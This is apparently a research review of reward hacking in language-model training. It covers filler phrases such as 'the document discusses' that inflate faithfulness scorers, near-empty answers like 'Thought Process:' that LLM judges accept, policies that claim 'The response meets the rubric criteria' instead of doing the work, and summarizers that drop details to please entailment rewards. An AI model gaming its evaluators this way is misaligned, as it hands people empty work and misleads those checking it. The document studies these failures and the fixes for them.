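To find filler that might raise scores, Ramprasad and Wallace took the fifth of summaries that each scorer rated highest and looked for word pairs that were unusually common in them. The top 100 included "the document" and "document discusses", which they combined into the fragment "the document discusses". They also wrote a sentence that asserts faithfulness, such as "The summary entails the information the document discusses." They scored each phrase first in place of the summary and then appended to it.

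With SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, replacing a whole summary with a filler phrase raised the score by more than 0.2 points on average (on a scale from 0 to 1). Appending a phrase to the summary raised the score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting the summary's errors. This gain was often larger than that from replacing a small summarizer, such as Llama-7B, with a much stronger one, such as GPT-4.

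MiniCheck gave a score of 0.005 to the claim that water has a "structural memory". Adding "The document discusses" after the claim raised the score to 0.49. The table shows this and three other examples that Ramprasad and Wallace picked for their paper because they are striking. The last column is the plain average of the claim's score and the filler's score.

| Scorer | Claim alone | Filler alone | Claim plus filler | Plain average |
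|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.63 |

### How an empty sentence dilutes an error

Filler can raise a summary's score only if the filler itself scores well. A scorer that checks only for support may accept a phrase like "the document discusses", since nearly every document discusses something. The scorers may also have learned to associate these words with faithful summaries, since the words come from summaries that scored well.

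The rest can be simple arithmetic. If a summary has n sentences with an average score of m, and someone adds k filler sentences that each score f, the new average is:

new score = (n × m + k × f) / (n + k)

Suppose a checker gives 0.1 to the false sentence about demolishing the bridge and 0.9 to a second, correct sentence about the cracks. The summary's score is the average, 0.5. One filler sentence that scores 0.98 raises the average to 0.66, and a second raises it to 0.74, although the false sentence is still there. The worse the summary, the more filler raises its score. If the false sentence is corrected and then scores 0.9, the summary also scores 0.9, and one filler sentence adds less than 0.03.

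The scores in the MiniCheck and UniEval examples match the plain average almost exactly. The AlignScore and SummaC-Conv scores were well above it, so averaging can't fully explain them. Perhaps the filler also changed how those two scorers rated the claim beside it.

Even a small gain from filler can matter in GRPO, because GRPO divides each score's difference from the group mean by the spread of the group's scores. If three summaries in a group of four score 0.5 and filler raises the fourth to 0.66, the fourth gets an advantage of about 1.7. It would get the same advantage with a score of 0.51.

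### GPT-4o-mini and its prior knowledge

Neither phrase changed ChatGPT-DA's scores much. It rates the summary as a whole, so there is no average over sentences for filler to raise. The test was also fairly easy, since Ramprasad and Wallace pooled the word pairs across scorers and didn't search for phrases that GPT-4o-mini in particular overrates.

ChatGPT-DA had a different weakness, which appeared in tests on ConflictBank, a dataset built from Wikipedia. The dataset contains true claims, false versions of them, and documents rewritten to support the false versions. When a rewritten document is the source, the false claim is faithful and the true one isn't. A scorer that relied only on the source would handle original and rewritten documents equally well.

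With ordinary documents, GPT-4o-mini scored the unsupported claim above the supported one in 0.2% of cases. With rewritten documents it did so in 3.1%, and the average gap between supported and unsupported claims also narrowed. The model apparently gave some credit to claims that matched what it had learned in training. This bias is modest, and the documents were artificial, but it could matter for fiction or for recent news that contradicts the training data. A policy trained on such a scorer might not be penalized for replacing what the source says with what is generally true.

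### Near-empty answers as a reward problem

Developers often use a prompted language model as the reward for questions with known answers. This judge receives the question, a reference answer and the policy's answer, and outputs yes or no. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a training run in which Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged answers from the policy, Qwen2.5-7B. During training, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 separate questions, 94% of the trained policy's answers were just "Thought Process:", and another 3% were "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of the answers correct.

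The run included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. An answer that becomes a thousand times more likely then loses only about 0.07, which is little compared with a reward of 1. Regularization can work better. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a policy training on school mathematics learned to raise its score from a small judge by adding extra brackets and HTML tags. A KL penalty and gradient regularization, which penalizes large gradients during training, each prevented most of this.

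After the failed run, Zhao and colleagues tested a range of judges on ten near-empty answers, including a blank space, a colon, "Thought process:" and the word "Solution" in four languages. None answers the question, so every acceptance is a false positive. The table gives the average false-positive rate over all ten answers and five sets of questions, and the highest rate for any one answer on any one set. The last column shows agreement with human verdicts on 500 ordinary answers, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

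| Judge | Average rate (%) | Highest rate (%) | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6 | 95.1 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 | not given |
| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 | not given |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1 | 11.5 | 0.91 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.90 |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with humans almost as closely as GPT-4o did, but it accepted near-empty answers more than four times as often. Ordinary answers are almost never just a colon, so measuring agreement on them does not reveal this flaw.

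Larger judges were not reliably safer. In the Qwen2.5 family, false positives were rare at 7 and 14 billion parameters but common again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large judge sometimes solves the problem itself and compares the reference with its own solution, ignoring the policy's answer. They had noticed Claude 4 doing this occasionally. To partly test the idea, they removed the question from the prompt. Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school mathematics, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions. If they are right, the failure resembles GPT-4o-mini's problem with the rewritten documents, since in both cases the model relies on its own knowledge instead of the text it is supposed to check.

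Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote over five attempts had mixed effects. This combination cut the rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 51% to 5% on one set of questions, but raised the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 13% to 88% on grade-school mathematics.

### Repairing the judge

As a fix, Zhao and colleagues propose training the judge on empty answers. They had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions to 20,000 questions and kept only the first sentence of each, typically an announcement like "To solve the problem, we need to find the mode, median, and average…". They labelled all of these sentences incorrect, added them to 160,000 existing examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the mixture. The resulting model, Master-RM-7B, accepted almost none of the ten test answers, even though its training data contained none of them.

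The added examples account for only part of the improvement. Multi-sub RM, the same base model trained on the 160,000 existing examples alone, had already lowered the average rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. Adding the truncated solutions lowered it further to 0.1% and cut the highest rate from 11.5% to 2.9%, with no real loss of agreement with humans. Zhao and colleagues tested the repaired judge only on fixed answers and didn't train a policy against it.

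Fine-tuning can make a judge easier to exploit. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, fine-tuned a small judge to verify mathematics answers, which raised both its precision and its recall. They then used it as a reward, alongside a rule-based check, to train Qwen2.5-7B. After about 450 training iterations, the reward rose sharply while the score from GPT-4o, the held-out evaluator, fell. The policy had begun to answer with a single "{" or with long stretches of gibberish. The same judge without fine-tuning did not cause this collapse, and neither did xVerify-3B-Ia, another fine-tuned verifier, which outputs a verdict without written reasoning. The reward from xVerify-3B-Ia stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training.

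Banning specific phrases would be a weak fix. Zhao and colleagues searched a large collection of text for sentences similar to their test answers, and GPT-4o accepted one of them, "Let's do this step by step," on half of the grade-school problems. Lyu and colleagues repeated an earlier training experiment twice, adding a rule that rejected the exploited pattern. Exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later, with a different pattern.

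Newer judges have improved unevenly. Lyu and colleagues also tested two Qwen models from 2026 on 14 near-empty or manipulative answers. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted "Thought process:" on 3.2% of problems but a lone "{" on 84.7%. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5%, the word "True" on 0.4%, and none of the others.

### Answers that vouch for themselves

The run that Zhao and colleagues describe resembles the test in which filler replaced the whole summary. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer match to the sentence asserting faithfulness. They trained models on science questions with a reward from Qwen3-32B, which checked each answer against a rubric of weighted criteria. Before reinforcement learning, one of their policies learned from the answers of a larger model that had seen the rubric and been told to maximize the score.

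During training, this policy increasingly praised its own answers instead of supplying the content. When asked to derive a formula in statistical physics, it described a derivation without giving one, claimed to have written at least 7,000 words, and added "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave it full marks. A policy prepared differently wrote out formulas and scored 0.648.

By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the first policy's answers for this kind of language. When the same judge regraded the flagged answers with an instruction to give no credit for mere claims of correctness, the policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The regrading isn't fully independent, since it used the same model, but it shows that the judge could detect such claims once the prompt mentioned them.

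The phrases probably came from the larger model's answers, although that model had been told not to mention the rubric. The second policy had learned from the probabilities the larger model assigned to each word of the policy's own drafts, rather than from complete answers. Only 1.7% of its answers were flagged, and its score barely changed on regrading. This fits what Lyu and colleagues found, that a policy exploits what it already tends to write. In a separate run without the instruction to maximize the score, a policy first trained on the larger model's answers learned to write outlines that earned credit without the required content.

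### What happened to the robust judge

These runs confirm the general forecast about filler, since policies did learn to write empty text that a scorer accepts. They don't confirm it for the four scorers that Ramprasad and Wallace had found vulnerable, because none of the runs used one of those as the reward. For those scorers, the nearest equivalents would be vacuous sentences that a trained checker accepts, or claims that are trivially true. The forecast was also wrong about which scorers would reward filler. The prompted model was the safe choice in the tests on fixed summaries, but the judges that rewarded empty answers in training were mostly prompted models.

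Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini itself as a reward, having it check answers to medical and science questions against rubrics. Every 25 training steps, they measured the share of newly credited criteria that all three models on their held-out panel rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. On HealthBench, the medical policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

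The policy wasn't using filler. GPT-4o-mini mistakenly gave credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, merely implied the required content, or were on topic but missed the specific point. A stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, made the same kinds of mistakes about a seventh as often, and its rejected share stayed between 15% and 28% without rising.

This doesn't contradict the finding that GPT-4o-mini ignored two filler phrases in summaries, because checking a rubric is a different task from judging faithfulness. But that finding doesn't show that prompted judges are robust in general. Whether a filler phrase raises a prompted judge's score depends on the model, the task and the phrase, and a judge that ignores filler can still reward other shortcuts.

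### Are such inputs a fair test?

Ramprasad and Wallace defend the filler test on the grounds that developers present these scorers as suitable for any pair of source and summary. This is their reply to the objection that no sensible summarizer ends a summary with "the document discusses", so the scorers' mistakes on text unlike anything they were built for are of little interest.

It is reasonable to test a scorer on strange inputs if it will serve as a reward. Training is designed to move the policy toward whatever scores well, which takes it away from its original distribution. In Zhao and colleagues' run, the policy began as an ordinary language model and ended up giving the same two-word answer to almost every question.

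The objection still partly holds, because the policy has to produce the strange text by chance before training can reinforce it. Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation unless they planted examples. Huang and colleagues planted none, and their larger policy still found the lone brace, but only after about 450 iterations.

"Thought process:" is easier to find because it is a natural way to begin an answer, and the policy only has to stop there. "The document discusses" is probably easy to find too. Ramprasad and Wallace took the phrase from real summaries, so a summarizer may well write it occasionally without being rewarded for it.

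## Summarizers trained on an entailment score

The training runs described so far mostly rewarded answers to mathematics, science or health questions. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) ran a more direct test in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*. They trained a summarizer with a faithfulness scorer as its reward, measured changes in how much it copied from the source and how long its summaries were, and asked people to rate the summaries.

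### The reward

The scorer was an entailment model with 11 billion parameters. It was a version of T5-XXL, a Google language model, fine-tuned on a set of entailment examples called ANLI. The model reads an article and a summary and outputs "1" if the article entails the summary and "0" if it doesn't. The reward for a summary is the natural logarithm of the probability of "1", combined with a KL penalty:

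reward = (1 − α) × ln P(entailed) + α × ln(P_anchor / P_policy)

P_anchor is the probability of the summary under the anchor (the supervised summarizer from which training started), and P_policy is its probability under the current policy. The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and a larger α keeps the policy closer to the anchor.

The logarithm makes the reward steep for bad summaries and almost flat for good ones. Raising the entailment probability from 0.1 to 0.9 adds 2.2 to the first logarithm, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds only 0.1.

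The effect of α is easiest to see in the ideal policy, the one training would reach if it worked perfectly. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula for this policy, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/λ), where λ is the coefficient of the KL penalty, and rescales the results to sum to one. Here λ equals α/(1 − α), so the multiplier simplifies to P(entailed) raised to the power (1 − α)/α, which is 9 for α = 0.1 and 4 for α = 0.2. Suppose two summaries are equally likely under the anchor and have entailment probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. The ideal policy would produce the first about 200 times as often as the second with α = 0.1, but only about 10 times as often with α = 0.2.

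### The data and the baselines

Roit and colleagues trained mainly on XSum, where the summary is the article's opening sentence and the source is the rest. The opening sentence often contains names, ages or places that don't appear in the rest. According to earlier work they cite, only 20% of these reference summaries follow from their source. A summarizer trained on them therefore learns to add unsupported details.

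One baseline was an ordinary supervised summarizer. Two others used the same entailment model without reinforcement learning. The "filtered" summarizer was trained only on the 60% of training examples that the entailment model accepted. The other was trained on all of them, with a phrase before each article marking whether its summary had been accepted. At test time, it always received the phrase for accepted summaries. Roit and colleagues also included CLIFF and FactPegasus, two published methods for making summaries more faithful.

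Of the two main policies, the weakly regularized one had α = 0.1 and a sampling temperature of 1, and the strongly regularized one had α = 0.2 and a temperature of 0.3. A lower temperature makes the sampled summaries less varied. The table compares both policies with two of the baselines, and all four models have 11 billion parameters. Q² is a question-answering scorer that was not used in training, and ROUGE-1 measures the words shared with the reference summary. The last three rows are human ratings.

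| Measure | Supervised | Filtered | Strong regularization | Weak regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed (%) | 63.93 | 74.54 | 83.17 | 94.66 |
| Q² | 41.08 | 43.01 | 48.40 | 54.84 |
| ROUGE-1 | 45.32 | 43.84 | 44.80 | 41.77 |
| Coverage (%) | 68.93 | 69.21 | 72.08 | 75.03 |
| Density | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Length (words) | 21.69 | 20.74 | 20.14 | 17.72 |
| Attributable to the article (%) | 27.3 | 31.3 | 39.0 | 56.6 |
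| Captures the main idea (%) | 61.6 | 61.3 | 70.6 | 78.0 |
| Concise (%) | 35.0 | 34.3 | 45.3 | 61.0 |

### Drift and improvement together

Both policies changed in the directions that the failures of FactCC and DAE would predict. With weak regularization, coverage rose by 6 points, density rose by about a quarter, and the summaries became 18% shorter. Strong regularization produced smaller changes in the same directions and kept ROUGE-1 close to the supervised level. The extra copying was mild in both cases, since a density below 1 means that the policy mostly reused single words and short fragments from the article rather than whole sentences.

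The summaries also improved according to human raters. For 100 test articles, three raters answered yes-or-no questions about each summary. The share they found attributable to the article rose from 27.3% to 56.6% under weak regularization, with a margin of error of about 5 points on each figure. They found only 23.6% of the reference summaries attributable, so the policy was far more faithful than the examples its anchor had learned from. Filtering the training data with the same scorer helped much less.

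The extra copying probably accounts for some of the improvement, but it is unlikely to account for most of it. Roit and colleagues didn't train an ordinary summarizer that copies as much, but two published methods, CLIFF and FactPegasus, are a rough substitute for one. CLIFF's summaries had a coverage of 73% and a density of 1.21, and raters found only 28.3% of them attributable. FactPegasus copied more than either policy, with a coverage of 78% and a density of 1.42, yet only 62% of its summaries passed the entailment model's check. Both methods use smaller models, so comparing them with an 11-billion-parameter policy is unfair, but the smallest policy, with 220 million parameters, also beat CLIFF, at 38.3%.

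The reward and the ratings from people who checked the summaries against the article both rose, so the drift was not reward hacking for the average summary.

### The errors that remained

The entailment model accepted far more summaries than the raters did. It accepted 63.93% of the supervised summaries, about 37 points more than the raters, and 94.66% of the weakly regularized policy's summaries, about 38 points more. The gap was nearly the same in both cases, but it should have widened if training had mainly exploited the scorer. This evidence is imprecise, because the raters saw only 100 articles while the model's acceptance rates cover the whole test set. The raters also had instructions to answer "no" for any slight deviation, and all three agreed on attribution in only 60% of cases. The gap was 43 or 44 points for the filtered summarizer and the strongly regularized policy, though the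 difference from the other two may be partly noise.

The scorer can become less useful even if the gap between its acceptance rate and the raters' stays constant. The raters rejected 72.7% of the supervised summaries. The entailment model's acceptance rate was 37 points higher than theirs, so it must have accepted at least half of the summaries they rejected. After training, the raters rejected 43.4%, and the entailment model must similarly have accepted at least 88% of these. Both estimates assume that the 100 articles are typical of the test set. Training had removed many of the errors that the scorer could detect, so the reward now provided little signal for removing the rest.

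Roit and colleagues examined 39 of the policy's summaries that a majority of raters had rejected. In 28, the problem was a small addition, usually a name, number, place or job title. One article mentioned Kevin O'Malley without giving his job, and the summary called him the Irish ambassador. The entailment model had accepted most of these additions. Roit and colleagues suspect the model drew on knowledge from its training, which would be the same weakness GPT-4o-mini showed with rewritten documents. Reinforcement learning probably didn't cause the policy to add such details, since the XSum references are full of them, but the scorer often failed to penalize them.

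### Dropped details

To see what the policy learned, Roit and colleagues saved it every 4,000 training steps and compared its summaries of the same articles. They used the strongly regularized policy and picked 60 cases in which the entailment model's classification changed from one saved version to the next, mostly from rejected to accepted. In 27 of the 60, the new summary left out a detail. For example, "arrested on suspicion of manslaughter" became "arrested". In 13 cases, a broader description replaced a specific one, such as "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida". The main claim changed in 16 cases, and 8 summaries named a different person or thing. Some summaries changed in more than one way.

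Omitting a detail improves a summary if the article doesn't support the detail, but makes the summary worse if the article supports it and readers want it. The human ratings can't fully distinguish these cases. Raters judged whether a summary captured the main idea, and the rise from 61.6% to 78.0% makes it unlikely that the policy was discarding central content. But none of the questions covered missing secondary details, and on the conciseness question, any detail outside the main idea counted against the summary. A policy that dropped every secondary detail, supported or not, could have scored well on all the questions.

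The forecast that summaries would become shorter was therefore correct, but the experiment only partly tested whether they would lose important content. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), which studies rewards from sentence checkers, cites the experiment as evidence that an entailment reward can make summaries more consistent but less informative. The ratings are compatible with a loss of secondary details but are evidence against a loss of main ideas.

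### Regularization and temperature

Roit and colleagues also varied α from 0.1 to 0.8 and used temperatures of 0.1, 0.3 and 1, for 24 runs in all. Lowering α raised the entailment rate and coverage, lowered ROUGE and made the summaries shorter. Raising the temperature also raised the entailment rate and lowered ROUGE. They suggest that more varied samples let the policy explore further from the reference summaries.

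At the same α, policies with a lower temperature had higher coverage, meaning they used more words from the article, but lower entailment rates. If the scorer mainly measured shared words, those policies should have scored higher. This is some evidence that the 11-billion-parameter entailment model relied less on overlap than FactCC and DAE did, although the comparison is between whole policies, not pairs of summaries that differ only in overlap.

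### When there is little to correct

The drift was much smaller on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with short summaries written by the posters. Roit and colleagues trained a policy on these posts with weak regularization and also tested it on CNN/DailyMail articles. The table gives each measure for the supervised summarizer first, then for the policy.

| Test set | Entailed (%) | Q² | Coverage (%) | Density | Length (words) |
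|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 94.11 → 99.39 | 74.34 → 77.55 | 91.40 → 92.89 | 3.86 → 4.14 | 27.69 → 26.57 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 92.53 → 95.00 | 69.52 → 71.08 | 94.67 → 95.24 | 5.50 → 5.32 | 30.14 → 28.16 |

Density even fell slightly on CNN/DailyMail. The entailment model had already accepted more than nine in ten supervised summaries on both datasets, and the logarithmic reward rises little when a summary that already passes comfortably improves. Without human ratings for these two datasets, it isn't clear whether the small gains were real.

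A later experiment with newer models shows that training on faithfulness scores can be worthwhile when the starting point is low. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, generated pairs of similar summaries and scored them with SummaC-Conv and with SBERTScore, which compares the meanings of sentences numerically. They kept a pair only if both scorers preferred the same summary, which removed about 27% to 37% of the pairs. They then used direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred summaries more likely without a separate reward model.

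On XSum, this training raised BART's AlignScore from 61.9 to 86.6. LLaMA-3.2, a newer model with 3 billion parameters, rose only from 86.1 to 88.7. Ye and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to compare the summaries for overall quality. It chose the trained BART's summaries over the ordinary BART's in 51.4% of comparisons, but the trained LLaMA's over the original LLaMA's in only 42.0%. Its explanations indicated that it chose summaries for their extra detail, some of which the trained models had left out. BART therefore gained a lot with no visible loss of overall quality, while LLaMA gained little and lost some quality. All of these evaluators are automatic, and AlignScore overrates filler, so the size of BART's gain is uncertain.

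### Small models and severe shortening

Roit and colleagues found one clear case of reward hacking, in their smallest model. They trained T5 models of three sizes with the same settings, and reinforcement learning raised the entailment rate of all three. The two larger models, with 770 million and 11 billion parameters, barely changed the length of their summaries, but the model with 220 million parameters began to write summaries half as long as the references.

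They offer two possible reasons. A larger policy may be better at satisfying both the scorer and the KL penalty. A larger anchor may also assign a lower probability to uninformative summaries, so the penalty discourages them more strongly. If the second reason is right, a small summarizer might benefit from imitating a stronger model. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) combined an entailment reward with training to imitate a larger teacher. The small model became more factually consistent than its teacher, and the quality of its summaries also improved.

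Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found severe shortening in a larger model. They also used PPO to train an XSum summarizer on the scores of entailment models trained on ANLI. Its summaries rapidly became shorter, and fewer of them contained numbers. Including a number is risky for a summarizer because it is easier to contradict than a vaguer phrase such as "several people".

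Eisenstein and colleagues trained T5-large, the same type of model whose summaries had barely changed in length in Roit and colleagues' comparison, and both teams trained for 20,000 steps. But Eisenstein and colleagues report the shortening for a KL penalty of λ = 0.03, whereas Roit and colleagues' α = 0.2 corresponds to a λ of 0.25, about eight times as large. That ratio is only a rough guide, because the two rewards may not be on exactly the same scale. Eisenstein and colleagues also used smaller scorers, with at most 3 billion parameters. The comparison fits a result by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, who prove that the loss from training on an imperfect reward grows as the reward's error increases and as the KL penalty weakens.

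The effect of shortening should also depend on how long the summarizer is trained. As with copying, early shortening may remove real errors, but once the unsupported details are gone, further shortening removes information that the source supports. Both raise the entailment rate, so a developer who watched only that rate could easily miss the change.

Eisenstein and colleagues call the summaries too short, but they didn't have people rate them. Their main held-out evaluator was a larger entailment model trained on the same data, so it is likely to score short summaries higher too. Their result therefore confirms the predicted drift more clearly than a loss of quality.

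Using the scorer to select training data is more cautious. *mFACE* (2022), a study of summarization in many languages, trained on examples that an entailment model rated as faithful. Compared with ordinary training, this raised attribution from 0.44 to 0.52 and informativeness from 0.37 to 0.45, but made the summaries slightly shorter. Another version, which used the entailment scores to control the summarizer, produced even shorter summaries and did worse on both measures. In Roit and colleagues' experiment, filtering shortened the summaries by only one word but raised attribution by only 4 points.

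### Averaging five scorers

If a policy can exploit one scorer's mistakes, combining several scorers might help, because a summary would have to get undeservedly high scores from most of them at once. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this with reward-model ensembles. They trained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting values and the sample of training text. For each task, they then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, which gave them 25 scorers per size.

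They built two kinds of ensemble from these scorers, each with five members. A "finetune ensemble" combines scorers that share the same pretrained model, and a "pretrain ensemble" combines scorers with different pretrained models. They combined the scores in several ways, including the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation, which penalizes answers whose scores vary across members.

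Ensembles did help when the reward models were trained on human preferences. When the largest of these models were used to pick the best of 64 summaries of a Reddit post, the chosen summary beat one from the original summarizer 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with a finetune ensemble and 90.0% with a pretrain ensemble, according to a still larger reward model. The next table shows results from reinforcement learning with the smallest reward models, which have 220 million parameters. The figures are average scores from the same larger reward model, so higher is better.

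| Reward | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.03 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | −0.40 | −0.46 | −1.78 |
| Finetune ensemble (mean) | −0.39 | −0.46 | −1.31 |
| Pretrain ensemble (mean) | −0.37 | −0.34 | −0.82 |

With small reward models and the weakest penalty, the score fell sharply in all three cases, though least for the pretrain ensemble. The scores kept rising over the same range of penalties when the reward models had 3 billion parameters.

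For the entailment reward, ensembles helped only slightly, and it hardly mattered whether their members shared a pretrained model. Policies trained on the ensemble wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, as did those trained on its individual members. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the entailment task is so narrow that all the scorers reward the same simple strategy of writing short summaries with little content.

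### Why shared errors survive

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much averaging can achieve. Suppose J scorers have errors of equal variance σ², and the average correlation between the errors of two scorers is ρ. The variance of the averaged error is then:

variance = σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0, and five scorers cut the variance to a fifth. If ρ is 0.5, they cut it only to 0.6 of its original value, as 1.7 independent scorers would. Adding more scorers with the same correlation could never do better than two independent ones. In a test with real reward models, Afrin and Shihab found that four were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

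More cautious ways of combining the scores don't solve the problem. If all five scorers rate a short summary 0.3 points too high, the mean, median and minimum all rise by 0.3. The standard deviation doesn't change, so a penalty for disagreement doesn't offset the increase. Afrin and Shihab prove that such a shared error can't be detected from the scores alone. Detecting it requires some outside measure of quality, such as human ratings.

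Training can also push a policy toward texts on which the members of an ensemble make the same mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier work on a simple classification problem, in which ensemble members disagreed near the boundary between two classes but were too confident far from their training data. A policy that writes unusually short summaries may be moving far from the scorers' training data too. If so, the scorers agree because they extrapolate in the same way, and their agreement doesn't show that they are right.

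Other studies are more optimistic about ensembles. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* found that conservative ways of combining the scores prevented overoptimization in best-of-n selection, and also in PPO with a small KL penalty. Its reward models learned from preferences generated by another model, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their three tasks. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a policy trained on the average of n reward models falls short of the ideal result by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This requires the models' errors to cancel out, which shared errors don't.

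Averaging the reward models' weights instead of their scores has the same limitation. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested a reward model built this way from several models with a common starting point. It scored biased responses higher than unbiased ones, and training a policy on it with PPO quickly made the policy more biased.

Part of the problem with an entailment reward would remain even if the scorers made no errors. Entailment models can't detect omissions, so averaging the scores of five perfect ones wouldn't stop a summarizer from leaving things out.

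## Reward models trained on human preferences

Entailment scorers ignore omissions, but a person choosing between two summaries can reject one because it leaves out something important. A reward model trained on such choices might therefore not push a summarizer to write less, but it can learn any shortcuts that people take when they choose. In experiments with preference rewards, the forecast of more copying was correct under some conditions. The forecast of shorter text was wrong, as the policies usually wrote more.

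### Copying that the labelers rewarded

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2 to summarize Reddit posts and CNN/DailyMail articles. Paid labelers read each text with four summaries and picked the best one. The researchers trained a reward model on 60,000 of these choices and used PPO with a KL penalty to fine-tune GPT-2 on the reward model's scores. Labelers kept judging new summaries during this training, and the researchers regularly retrained the reward model on the latest choices.

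The policy learned to copy whole sentences. The table compares it with a policy first trained on human-written summaries and a summarizer trained only on those summaries. The researchers judged accuracy themselves on 30 texts from each dataset and counted a summary as accurate if the source supported every statement in it.

| Summarizer | Sentences copied, Reddit (%) | Sentences copied, news (%) | Accurate, Reddit (of 30) | Accurate, news (of 30) |
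|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 71 | 98 | 26 | 29 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 6 | 30 | 11 | 20 |
| Supervised only | not given | not given | 8 | 19 |

The copying policy was by far the most accurate, and its accuracy doesn't depend on the labelers' judgment, so it would be a success if faithfulness were the only goal. Its overall quality was less impressive, given the 60,000 human choices used to train it. Labelers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, but they slightly preferred the first three sentences of the text to its summaries, choosing those sentences in 55% of the comparisons on Reddit and 60% on news.

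Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy and redundancy but didn't mention copying. GPT-2 already copied some of the time, and training reinforced this because the copied summaries were accurate. But this doesn't explain why labelers preferred a text's first three sentences to human-written summaries in 97% of Reddit comparisons and 89% of news comparisons. The other explanation is that some labelers mainly checked whether a summary was copied, because that is much faster than checking its meaning. Collecting labels during training made this hard to catch, since a careless labeler's choices could enter the training data before quality checks flagged them. On Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time but with the labelers only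 46% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

If careless checking was the cause, the reward model learned the shortcut from the labels. It may have predicted its labelers' choices correctly, and asking the same labelers to evaluate the policy could not have revealed the problem. FactCC and DAE learned to favor copied text in a similar way, from rules that always labeled it as correct.

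Copying also depended on the policy's starting point. Starting from a supervised summarizer reduced copying on Reddit from 71% to 6%, even though labelers preferred the summaries from the policy that copied more in 80% of comparisons. More copying would presumably have earned a higher reward, but the supervised summarizer rarely copied whole sentences, so training had few examples of it to reinforce. Lyu and colleagues later found the same dependence on what the policy already tended to produce in their mathematics experiments.

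### Training the labelers

A year later, many of the same researchers tried again with more closely supervised labelers. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected labels in large batches, which left time to check them. They gave labelers detailed instructions and regular feedback, answered questions in a shared chat room, and dismissed the lowest performers. Before comparing two summaries, labelers wrote down what they understood from each one without seeing the original post. The labelers now agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons in a test set, while the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. Each comparison had only two summaries, so chance agreement was 50%.

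Here, preference training did not consistently increase copying, which Stiennon and colleagues measured as the share of a summary's word pairs that also occur in the post in the same order. Training lowered this share from 48.9% to 46.0% for the 6.7-billion-parameter policy and raised it from 49.0% to 53.3% for the 1.3-billion-parameter policy. The forecast of more copying was therefore wrong for the larger policy and only weakly right for the smaller one.

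The improvement can't be attributed to better labels alone, because these policies also started from supervised summarizers and were larger than GPT-2. The labelers still slightly preferred copied text. When both summaries came from the larger supervised model, they chose the one with more copying 56.4% of the time, and the larger reward model scored that one higher 58.0% of the time.

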